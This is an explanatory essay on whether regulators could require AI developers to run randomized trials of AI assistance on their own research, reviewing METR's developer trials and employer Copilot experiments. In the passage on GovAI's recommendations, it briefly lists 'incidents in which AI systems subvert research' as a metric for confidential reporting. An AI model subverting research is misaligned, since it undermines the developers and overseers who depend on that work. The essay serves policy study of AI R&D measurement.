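# Could Regulators Require AI Developers to Run Randomized Trials of AI Assistance on Their Own Research?

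## What a mandated productivity trial is and what it is for

A mandated productivity trial is an experiment that a regulator would order an AI developer to run on its own research work, to measure how much AI assistance speeds that work up. The developer randomly assigns the assistance to some research tasks or staff members, then compares the results with and without it. The idea comes from a debate about AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems in the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems.

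Frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models, already use AI in their own research, and staff often start using new models for this before the public sees them (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). *When AI Builds AI* reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from these companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants disagreed widely about where this use of AI leads. Some expected improvements to compound into very fast progress, while others expected a plateau. They broadly agreed, though, that very fast progress was possible and that governments should prepare for it. To prepare, governments need to know how much AI already speeds up this research, and at present they depend mostly on what companies choose to publish.

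### A small trial and its result

Suppose a research team has forty tasks to do this month, such as fixing a data pipeline, rerunning an experiment with different settings or writing a new test for a model. If the researchers choose when to use AI, they will probably use it where they expect it to help. Comparing the tasks done with AI to those done without it would then confuse the effect of the AI with how easy the AI-assisted tasks were, which is a form of selection effect.

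So the team flips a coin for each task to decide whether the researcher may use the AI assistant (the AI arm) or works without it (the comparison arm). Tasks still vary in difficulty and researchers in speed, but the coin flip doesn't depend on either, so these differences tend to even out between the arms as the number of tasks grows. The remaining gap between the arms is an estimate of uplift, the causal effect of having the AI. The unit of randomization here is the task, but it could also be a working day, a person or a team.

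The essay *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution* describes a simpler version, which splits a company's engineers into two groups and gives both the same coding exercises. Its author had not yet met a company willing to send its whole development team to a lab for six to twelve months, because executives feared that doing so would put them out of business. Randomly choosing which tasks in the ordinary queue are done with AI is much less disruptive, because everyone stays at work and only some of the work is done without it. This still burdens the firm somewhat, while much of the benefit of knowing the answer goes to outsiders, which is one reason to consider making such trials mandatory.

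Now suppose the typical task took nine hours in the comparison arm and six in the AI arm. The speedup factor is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, so here it is 9/6 = 1.5. Many studies give percentages instead, which are easy to convert incorrectly. If tasks take *p* percent longer with AI, the factor is 1/(1 + *p*/100), with *p* negative when tasks take less time.

| Task time with AI | Speedup factor |
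|---|---|
| 19% longer | 0.84 |
| unchanged | 1.00 |
| 20% shorter | 1.25 |
| 33% shorter | 1.5 |
| 50% shorter | 2 |
| 90% shorter | 10 |

The 19% in the top row is a real result that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained in 2025 from experienced open-source developers. The University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace* reproduces the study's abstract. Percentages become a poor guide to size at the other end of the table, where going from 50% shorter to 90% shorter less than doubles the percentage but raises the speedup factor fivefold, from 2 to 10.

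With only forty tasks, the team's estimate of 1.5 is imprecise. If a typical task takes anywhere from half to twice the central value, the 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 2.3. If the team repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true factor. Because this interval includes both 1 and 2, the team cannot rule out either no effect or a doubling. With four hundred equally uneven tasks, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.3 to 1.7, but it would still account only for chance. If the firm had put unusually AI-friendly tasks in the queue, the interval would be centered too high, even with four hundred tasks.

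### Share, speedup and acceleration

People discussing AI R&D automation often conflate the share of the work that AI performs, the speedup on tasks, and the acceleration of AI progress, though these can differ greatly.

Companies most readily publish AI's share of their code. Anthropic, for example, puts AI's share of its approved code at over 80%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence of rapid automation, but such a number may imply little about speed. DX's *AI productivity gains*, a vendor's newsletter, mentions a Microsoft study in which coding took up only about 14% of developers' time, or 5.6 hours of a forty-hour week. If an AI system wrote all of that code instantly, the week's work would take 34.4 hours, a speedup factor of 1.16. Two hours of checking the AI's code would reduce the factor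 to 1.10, and six hours of checking would make the developer slightly slower than before, even though AI would still write 100% of the code.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists devised for systems with several possible bottlenecks. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the original working time by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). With *f* at 14% the ceiling is 1.16, at 50% it is 2, and at 90% it is 10. Researchers at an AI company may well spend more of their time on code than the developers in the Microsoft study, and their AI tools now help with much besides code, so the 1.16 ceiling should not be applied to them. The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but it may change. When code takes less time to write, people write scripts and run side experiments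 that they would once have skipped, and AI's share of the work rises without any of the old tasks going faster.

Inferring faster AI progress from faster tasks is a further, less certain step. A lab whose researchers do everything at their desks twice as fast does not necessarily improve its models twice as fast. Experiments have to wait for computing power, and large training runs can last three months or more. Extra research effort partly duplicates existing effort, and good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Chan, Winter and colleagues review these constraints and judge the evidence on several of them to be mixed or indirect. They treat the "returns to research effort", *r*, as central to diminishing returns. It describes whether, once AI does all the research, the automated workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress speeds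 up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. A productivity trial does not measure *r*, so even a very precise speedup factor leaves that part of the question open.

Benchmarks of AI models currently give conflicting evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's benchmarking of its recent Mythos models suggested a new, steeper trend, but independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speedup.

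A modest measured speedup does not prove safety either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI could take over almost all of AI research while progress still depended on one task that only people could do, such as setting the research direction. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

### Why a regulator would want the causal number

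Several proposed rules depend on how much AI contributes to AI development. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require reports on some internal models, including any that has shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI, as quoted by IFP. Someone would have to decide what counts as material. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider conditions on continued development and limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Developers' own safety frameworks also contain thresholds for AI research capability. A threshold based on the share of AI-written code may burden a firm whose research has hardly sped up, while one based on a visible jump in capabilities may be triggered too late to be useful.

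A claim that AI accelerates research is causal, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI. The usual evidence covers only what happened. A count of AI-written code, for example, doesn't separate out the code that people would have written anyway or the code that nobody needed.

Staff surveys do at least address the comparison, since respondents estimate how long the work would have taken them without AI. In a post about a survey of AI use, METR (2026) notes that public survey estimates of productivity gains have tended to be higher than estimates from field experiments, though it is hard to determine by how much surveys overstate the gains. A regulator could correct for the overstatement if it were constant but could do little if it changed over time, and there are reasons to expect that it would. Chan and colleagues observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*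 that people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it, and that researchers may stop mentioning tasks they no longer think of as part of their job. METR still favours surveys as a complement to trials because they are cheap, broad and easy to run inside a large AI company, and can cover questions that no experiment could.

Companies also have reasons to skew unverified figures. Toner and colleagues mention that they may disclose results selectively to attract investment, which would favour high numbers, while Chan and colleagues mention that they may understate results for fear of government intervention. A firm can bias a randomized trial too, but the trial gives an inspector specific records to check: a list of tasks, a record of the random assignment and a set of completion times.

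### The nearest published proposal

The closest published equivalent to a mandated trial is one of the fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper largely from the research organisation GovAI. Chan and colleagues call the metric "AI R&D Performance RCTs" (randomized controlled trials). It compares three groups on AI research tasks: people working alone, people working with AI, and AI systems working alone. The mixed teams follow a protocol fixed in advance, which might let the human review the AI's output, redirect the AI or take over parts of the task. The organisers then report how well each group did and the size of the gaps between them.

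The first two groups correspond to the comparison arm and the AI arm of the forty-task example, and the gap between them measures uplift. If the AI-only group beats the mixed teams, the human is adding nothing on those tasks and the potential for full automation is greater. If the mixed teams win, people still contribute. That result suggests that human oversight still improves the work if the human's role was mainly to supervise, but it has no bearing on oversight if the human and AI simply divided up the task.

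Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of the metric as "moderate". Skilled machine-learning staff are expensive to recruit as participants, someone has to design the collaboration protocols, and the groups need matching sets of tasks. Where results for human experts already exist, adding an AI-only group costs very little. As a lighter but less objective substitute, they suggest asking researchers for their own estimates.

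They list several limitations. The metric relies on prepared test tasks, which leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague objectives, long timescales and coordination between projects. Results can change with details of the setup. Human participants differ in skill and perform less reproducibly than AI systems, so a trial this year may not be comparable with one next year. The size of the gap depends on how expert the participants are. It also depends on the choice of tasks, because long, ambiguous projects favour collaboration and well-defined ones favour AI working alone. A regulator's trial on a developer's real task queue would avoid the artificiality of test tasks but keep all the other problems, and results from different companies would be harder to compare because no two queues are alike.

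Chan and colleagues did not propose the metric as a legal duty either. In their table of recommendations, they list it among the metrics companies might track, to see whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research, and warn that it takes significantly more effort than benchmarks or surveys. They recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, and pick out four metrics for this purpose: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of spending that goes on computing power. A blog post summarising the paper, also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, likewise says the metrics are for AI companies to track, "primarily but not exclusively".

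As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have proposed a law requiring such trials. Searches of the web and preprints found only separate calls for companies to run trials and for laws on reporting. In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra says it would be great if companies ran randomized trials on their own rollouts of internal products, which is a hope about what they might do voluntarily. The September paper by Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, comes closest to proposing a legal requirement. It calls on policymakers to consider requiring standardized reports of AI R&D indicators, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of efficiency improvements, and to consider placing independent auditors inside some companies. Its main text does not mention randomized trials.

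Some people who want the data are also reluctant to compel companies to provide it. IFP urges companies to publish a long list of metrics on AI R&D automation but advises against legally requiring this, preferring that public disclosure mandates concentrate on risk management. Some workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that companies had been willing to share information with agencies informally, and the workshop report warns that strict legal requirements could give company lawyers more say over what gets shared. That worry applies less to a trial than to a disclosure rule, because companies can informally share only the data they already have, and without a trial they have no comparison arm to report on.

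## What the METR trials of 2025 and 2026 found

METR has run two randomized trials of AI assistance with open-source developers, who write software whose code anyone may read, use and modify. It told participants that it was doing so partly to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research itself. Both trials randomized individual tasks, as in the forty-task example. In the trial published in 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A follow-up that began in August 2025 suggested a speedup, but METR does not trust the estimate because so many developers by then disliked working without AI.

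### How the 2025 trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 contributions each. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards.

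Each developer listed real work, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke anything longer than two hours into smaller pieces where possible. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether to allow AI. (It randomized 25 early tasks differently, but leaving them out changes the result only from 19% to 20%.) The developers did the tasks in any order they liked. They usually submitted each finished change to another developer on the project for review, then made any corrections the reviewer wanted.

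Fixing the task list before the coin flip kept AI from changing what counted as a task. Some earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests (sets of changes that a developer proposes to a project). AI can raise those counts without increasing the work done, because it may write wordier code or lead developers to split their changes into smaller pull requests.

In the AI arm, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they expected no benefit. In the comparison arm, they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete built on a language model, but could still use search engines. The trial was therefore designed to estimate the effect of allowing AI, whether or not the developer used it on a given task. Most developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet with Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant that can search files, edit them and run commands. METR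 held a half-hour call with each of them to teach them to use Cursor.

METR paid participants $150 an hour. They reported how long they had actively worked on each task and typically recorded their screens. Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly, but this applies to both arms. Becker and colleagues considered but rejected paying a bonus for each finished task instead, because developers might then split up their tasks or lower their standards.

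Task times vary a lot, so METR used the forecasts to reduce the noise. It fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI equals 1 if METR allowed AI on the task and 0 if it did not. The last term, ε, is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β is the difference in log time between the two arms for tasks with the same forecast. A difference in logs corresponds to a ratio of times, so exp(β) − 1 is the percentage change that AI causes. A change of +19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since exp(0.174) = 1.19.

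By chance, the coin flips put slightly longer tasks in the AI arm. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for tasks in the comparison arm. Dividing the average time in the AI arm by the average in the comparison arm shows tasks taking 34% longer with AI, but the regression, which adjusts for the forecasts, gives 19%. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the forecasts could not depend on which arm a task ended up in, and adjusting for them does not bias the result.

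### The gap between perceived and measured speedup

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and after the trial asked the developers how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. The experts and the developers had expected AI to save time, and the developers still believed that it had.

| Source of the figure | Task time with AI | Speedup factor |
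|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 0.84 |

In its account of the follow-up trial, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer for the measured result. The slowdown could therefore have been very small or about twice the central estimate. Even the low end is far from the 20% saving the developers reported.

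It's not clear why the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed so badly. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer had to imagine how long the AI-assisted work would have taken without it. Nate Rush, one of the paper's lead authors, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect. In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) says it considered presenting this gap alone as its main public finding, without emphasising whether AI had sped developers up or slowed them down.

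Developers wrongly predicted that AI would speed them up on average, but their forecasts were still informative about how tasks compared. Tasks they expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time in each arm. They also had some idea of where AI would help most. The slowdown shrank as the forecast saving grew, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

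### Why AI slowed these developers down

People who are free to ignore a tool should not lose time by having it if they can tell when it helps, so Becker and colleagues tried to explain the slowdown. They examined 21 possible causes using interviews, surveys, screen recordings and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. The trial was too small to confirm differences between subsets, and they call this part of the analysis speculative.

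Developers kept using a tool that slowed them down partly because they thought it was saving them time. The other explanations supported by evidence concern why AI helped so little. These developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them down more on kinds of task that they had done many times or could do from memory. AI could be very useful on unfamiliar work. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in managing code, thought that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. AI also struggled with the size and complexity of the projects, and sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. It lacked much of what the developers knew but had never written down, such as that an odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work.

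The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings that METR labelled by hand, developers spent about 9% of their time in the AI arm reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than in the comparison arm, but evidently didn't save enough time to make up for the new work.

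Developers disagreed about whether waiting for output mattered much, so Becker and colleagues could not settle the question. Several developers said that being in an experiment had sometimes led them to overuse AI. Those who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. Some may have accepted slower work because AI made it easier, as 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. AI might have led to worse first drafts, but corrections after review took an average of only 15 minutes in the AI arm and 9 in the comparison arm, and chance could explain the difference. Using more computation might also have worked better, for example by generating many attempts and having another model pick the best.

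Other unresolved explanations concern the trial itself. The tasks were shorter than the developers' usual work and left out code review and design discussions, which could have biased the result in either direction. Developers may also have done more than a task required when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work in the AI arm. But this too could be chance (*p* = 0.16), and the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the rest. Developers also chose the order of their work, so they could have saved the no-AI tasks for when they had more energy, but none reported doing so.

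Developers who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to take part. Becker and colleagues added this possibility in a later version of their paper; it was not among the 20 explanations in the first version. They had heard no such concern during recruitment, but one participant later said they would be unlikely to join a future trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

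The six explanations that Becker and colleagues consider unlikely are mostly ways in which the result could have been spurious:

- **An unfamiliar editor.** Developers who used similar editors in both arms still had a 24% slowdown.
- **Breaking the rules.** Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 labelled recordings from the comparison arm, and used none in about 16% of those from the AI arm. Both would make the arms more alike and so hide part of any effect.
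- **Unfinished tasks.** Developers failed to complete 7 comparison tasks and 6 AI tasks that they had committed to. Those who completed everything had a 21% slowdown. They also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because a task proved too hard, and METR found no sign that the assignment was the reason.
- **Bad time data.** The length of the screen recordings gives a 25% slowdown, against 24% from self-reported times on the same tasks. About 12% of tasks had no review by the end of the trial, so METR filled in an average time for corrections. Replacing these with extreme values moves the slowdown only to 14% or 23%.
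- **The choice of statistical method.** Four alternatives gave similar results.
- **Outdated models.** Most developers used models that were at or near the frontier at the time.

The remaining unresolved explanation is that the developers were not good enough at using AI, which is also an obvious criticism of the trial.

### Criticisms and two participants' accounts

Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. But Becker and colleagues report that the slowdown was similar for developers with and without earlier Cursor experience, and that it did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. Excluding up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks also made little difference.

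The evidence that AI speeds up developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience is weak. At first it came from a single developer, whom AI appeared to speed up by roughly 25%. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduces the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues still consider it plausible that much more experience could produce a speedup.

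In a blog post named after the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a software developer objects that the sample was small, that the scenario was specific, and that the result contradicts the developer's own experience. Because METR randomized tasks, the number of tasks matters as well as the number of people, and 246 tasks were just enough to distinguish a 19% slowdown from zero. But the standard interval, which begins at 2%, treats the tasks as separate observations. The interval was somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues allowed for chance in which developers took part as well as in which tasks were included, so it is reasonable not to be certain that there was any slowdown. The 19% is also an average, and Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed down three quarters of the developers and sped up the others.

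METR's researchers largely agree that the setting was unusual, and caution that the result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could speed people up substantially. They chose expert developers partly because earlier studies had found that AI helps less experienced workers more. This choice is useful to a regulator because researchers at AI companies are also skilled and work on code they know. But these researchers differ from the trial's developers in having earlier access to better models and probably writing a lot of short-lived experimental code.

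Developers in the trial necessarily knew which tasks they were doing with AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, by a writer whom the trial's paper thanks for close review, points out that a coding assistant has no reasonable placebo.

One participant, who maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, later wrote about his 19 tasks. He had little experience with AI agents before the trial but doubted that this explained much of the slowdown, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. The agent ignored conventions evident in neighbouring files, got stuck on trivial errors and needed constant checking. Writing many tests for one task took him 4 hours and 20 minutes with AI, against a forecast of one hour. He found some repetitive work more engaging with AI but didn't think it went any faster. If other developers also enjoyed the work more, they might have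 mistaken that for speed.

Another participant admitted holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as open-ended new work on which AI might have helped more. This selection effect would have made AI look less useful than it was. Soon after the results came out, the same participant wrote that the newest models were far more capable than those available at the start of the trial. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025. The 19% slowdown applies only to experts using early-2025 tools on mature code, and should not be used to estimate AI's current effect.

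### The follow-up trial

METR began the follow-up in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing, and described it in February 2026. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the earlier trial. METR again assigned tasks randomly and compared the times developers reported. It cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

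| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The negative numbers mean that tasks took less time, which is easy to get backwards because METR's wording is "a speedup of -18%". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' result as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial, apparently misreading it as another slowdown of about the same size. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warns about the opposite mistake in posts claiming that the follow-up had established an 18% productivity boost. Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speedup, even apart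 from the problems with the data.

The change between the trials is somewhat better supported. The shift in task times for returning developers, from 19% longer with AI to 18% shorter, is a little over two standard errors by a rough calculation from the two intervals, which is more than chance would usually produce. But only 10 of the original 16 returned, and they worked on different tasks for a third of the pay. Partly from conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

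### Why METR considers the follow-up unreliable

More developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even with pay and a free choice of tasks. Those who decline for this reason expect the most from AI, so the trial loses the developers whom AI may help most. One of the original participants was torn between contributing data and using AI. METR attributes most of the reluctance to higher expectations of AI but thinks that the cut in participants' pay probably contributed.

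Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI shortens six of them by 5% and the other four by half, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.4, a speedup factor of 1.30. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a factor of only 1.05. A larger trial would not correct this, because METR can randomize only the tasks it receives.

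This argument depends on developers being right about where AI helps, and the 2025 trial showed that they can be badly wrong about how much it helps. But the trial also found a smaller slowdown on tasks where they expected larger savings. If that was still true in the follow-up, AI probably did help more than average on the tasks they withheld. METR therefore considers its estimates likely lower bounds on the effect for these developers. It adds that the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

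In METR's follow-up trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the 2025 trial, developers left similar numbers of tasks unfinished in both arms. If developers abandon the no-AI tasks that are going badly, the ones left for comparison are the quicker ones, and AI looks less useful than it is. METR does not report how many tasks the follow-up lost this way.

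METR considers its time measurements unreliable for the developers who ran several AI agents at once. By late 2025, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for some time without help. While an agent worked, a developer would often turn to something unrelated. If a developer spends an hour moving between three agents and finishes three tasks, recording an hour for each task would triple the true working time. Recording only the minutes of attention that each task received would be more accurate, but few people can reliably remember those.

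METR judged four other problems to be less severe than the refusals and the withheld tasks. Two were the unfinished tasks and the difficulty of recording time. The third was that some developers chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, favouring work that suited AI, so time saved on those tasks may not translate into an equal gain in useful work. The fourth was that some developers produced work of different quality in the two arms, for example by writing more tests or documentation in one of them, and measuring time alone does not capture such differences.

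### How much the effect varied

METR published the data from the follow-up, and an outside analyst used it to look for differences in AI's effect across developers and tasks. Such differences would make it matter which developers and tasks were missing. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, first pooled the returning and new developers and found that tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's account of the withheld tasks, although TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and deliberately favoured one that gave a large difference.

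TFD then estimated a separate effect for each developer. The average reduction in this analysis was 7%, and the largest was 25%. The largest estimate is likely to be partly due to luck. TFD's method reduces this problem by pulling each estimate towards the average, but this also makes real differences between developers look smaller when each has done only a few tasks.

Finally, TFD made a rough allowance for missing tasks and developers. It assumed that the trial had lost half of the relevant tasks and half of the relevant developers, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings in the data. This gave an overall reduction in time of 20%, or a speedup factor of 1.25. TFD stresses that this is not a true correction, since nobody has data on the missing work, and it gives no margin of error.

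The effect could be larger than 20%, even though the assumptions lean towards a large effect. If the developer who avoided the 2-hour tasks was right that they would take 20 hours without AI, then AI made those tasks 10 times faster, far above anything in TFD's estimates. The data cannot show how common such tasks were.

### What the two trials mean for a mandate

Developers in the 2025 trial estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but the measured effect was a loss. Discounting their estimate for optimism would not have corrected it, because even a 100% discount would have given zero. Self-reported gains have since grown much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without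 AI. METR treated these ratings as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They came from METR's investigation of the company, which was not a randomized trial. METR does not appear to have published another trial since February 2026.

The follow-up shows why a regulator could not rely on volunteers to work without AI. As the tools improve, developers give up more by working without them, so the trial tends to lose the people and tasks that AI would help most. METR is considering shorter experiments, better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, but each change would solve only some of these problems. A legal order could stop a company from withdrawing, but its staff would still know which tasks they did not want to do without AI.

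Repeated trials could then miss the change a regulator wanted to detect. In the ten-task example, suppose a better model cuts each of the four withheld tasks from one hour to ten minutes and leaves the other six unchanged. The developer's true speedup factor rises from 1.30 to 1.66, but the trial still measures 1.05.

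## Randomized trials that employers have already run on their own staff

METR's participants were volunteers who could refuse to work without AI or withhold tasks from the study. An employer has more control, because it sets its staff's tasks and manages the software they use. Google, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer have each randomized AI coding tools among their own developers. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, so some of the companies that a mandate might cover have already run such trials. The trials, run between 2022 and 2024, tested tools that mainly suggested or adjusted code as people typed. Their effect sizes are out of date, but the practical problems the firms ran into are still relevant.

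### Switching off familiar tools for one task

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google software engineers each did the same coding task in June and July 2024, half with AI and half without. A separate team recruited the engineers by email and put the sessions in their calendars. Everyone filled in a questionnaire and had up to half an hour of training on the AI tools before the researchers randomly assigned them to the two arms, so the assignment could not influence their answers. The researchers included the comparison arm in the training as an incentive to take part.

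The engineers received ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logged messages from a made-up product. They were done when the code passed all its tests. Giving everyone the same task avoids the differences between tasks that METR had to adjust for, but completion times still ranged from 4 minutes to 4.5 hours. Google took the times from its software logs rather than from the engineers' own reports.

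Engineers in the AI arm used three features. One completed code as they typed, another adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and the third turned a written instruction into a code change. Some Google developers used these features much more than others, but all had access to them, so the comparison arm's instructions began with how to turn them off.

Engineers averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. The difference was statistically significant in a simple test on the logarithms of the times (*p* = 0.038). But by chance, 44% of the AI arm normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the comparison arm, and people who coded that much tended to finish the task faster. Adjusting for this and for seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time by 21%, a speedup factor of 1.27. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted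 result is not statistically significant. A firm free to choose its analysis after seeing the data could report whichever result it preferred, which is a good reason for a regulator to require pre-registration.

Paradis and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias because they were evaluating their own team's tools. They could not test the tools on outside developers, who had no access to them, and Google's intellectual property made it hard to have an outside firm run the study. A regulator that wanted an independent body to run a trial inside an AI company would probably meet the same objection about intellectual property.

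### Giving out a new tool by lottery

The other three firms tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then worked mainly as autocomplete. They ran the experiments to decide whether to adopt it, then shared the data with a group of economists, some of whom worked at Microsoft. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for 4,867 developers in total.

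Microsoft began a trial of Copilot in September 2022 with 1,746 employees. It randomized 616 of them individually and the other 1,130 in whole teams, which averaged about six people. Half received an email inviting them to sign up for Copilot. The comparison group received no message about the study. This probably limited any Hawthorne effect, but it would be hard to reconcile with asking staff for consent.

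Only 8.5% of the invited employees signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and within two weeks sign-ups reached 42.5%. By then AI coding tools were becoming well known, and people in the comparison group were asking for Copilot. Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April, and gave everyone access. The two groups' use of Copilot had differed substantially for only a couple of months.

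Accenture tried harder to get people to use Copilot. In July 2023, it randomly chose which of 320 developers in Southeast Asia would get access, offered those developers training, and asked their managers to encourage them to use it. Take-up levelled off at just over 60%. The control group got access in December. Accenture had to abandon another experiment when layoffs affected 42% of the participants.

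The electronics manufacturer planned to give Copilot to all 3,054 of its developers, so it randomized only the date each team was invited. Some teams got access six weeks before others. Staff are likely to accept a short delay more readily than a ban, but a short delay leaves little time to see a difference between the teams.

Many people with access never used Copilot, so comparing the arms directly gives the effect of offering the tool. To estimate the effect of using it, the economists had to adjust for take-up. Suppose that 40% of the people offered a tool use it, nobody else has it, and the group with the offer completes 10% more work on average. The simplest adjustment divides 10% by 0.4, giving a 25% effect on users. This assumes that an ignored invitation has no effect on anyone's work. The division also magnifies the error, by a factor of 2.4 when take-up is 42.5% and by almost 12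 when it is 8.5%. Cui and colleagues use a more elaborate method that gives more weight to weeks in which take-up differed most between the arms. Both methods estimate the effect on people who took up the offer, who may benefit more or less than their colleagues would.

The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. Across the three firms, using Copilot raised it by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. (The intervals here are calculated from standard errors published by Cui and colleagues.) Including the abandoned Accenture experiment, for which they had to guess who had used Copilot, lowers the estimate to 21%.

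The interval is this wide, even with almost 5,000 people, because the weekly counts were very noisy. Developers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture. The manufacturer had by far the most participants but the least precise result, because its arms differed so briefly. METR's first trial had a narrower interval with only 16 developers because it timed individual tasks, although it measured a different outcome.

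The signs about code quality were mixed. Microsoft's reviewers approved a larger share of code changes after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

Cui and colleagues also compared developers who had adopted Copilot with those who had not, without relying on the random assignment alone. This shows what a regulator might conclude from ordinary company records:

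| Firm | Change in pull requests, randomized estimate | Change in pull requests, estimate from who adopted and when |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +8% |
| Accenture | +18% | +53% |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | +2% |

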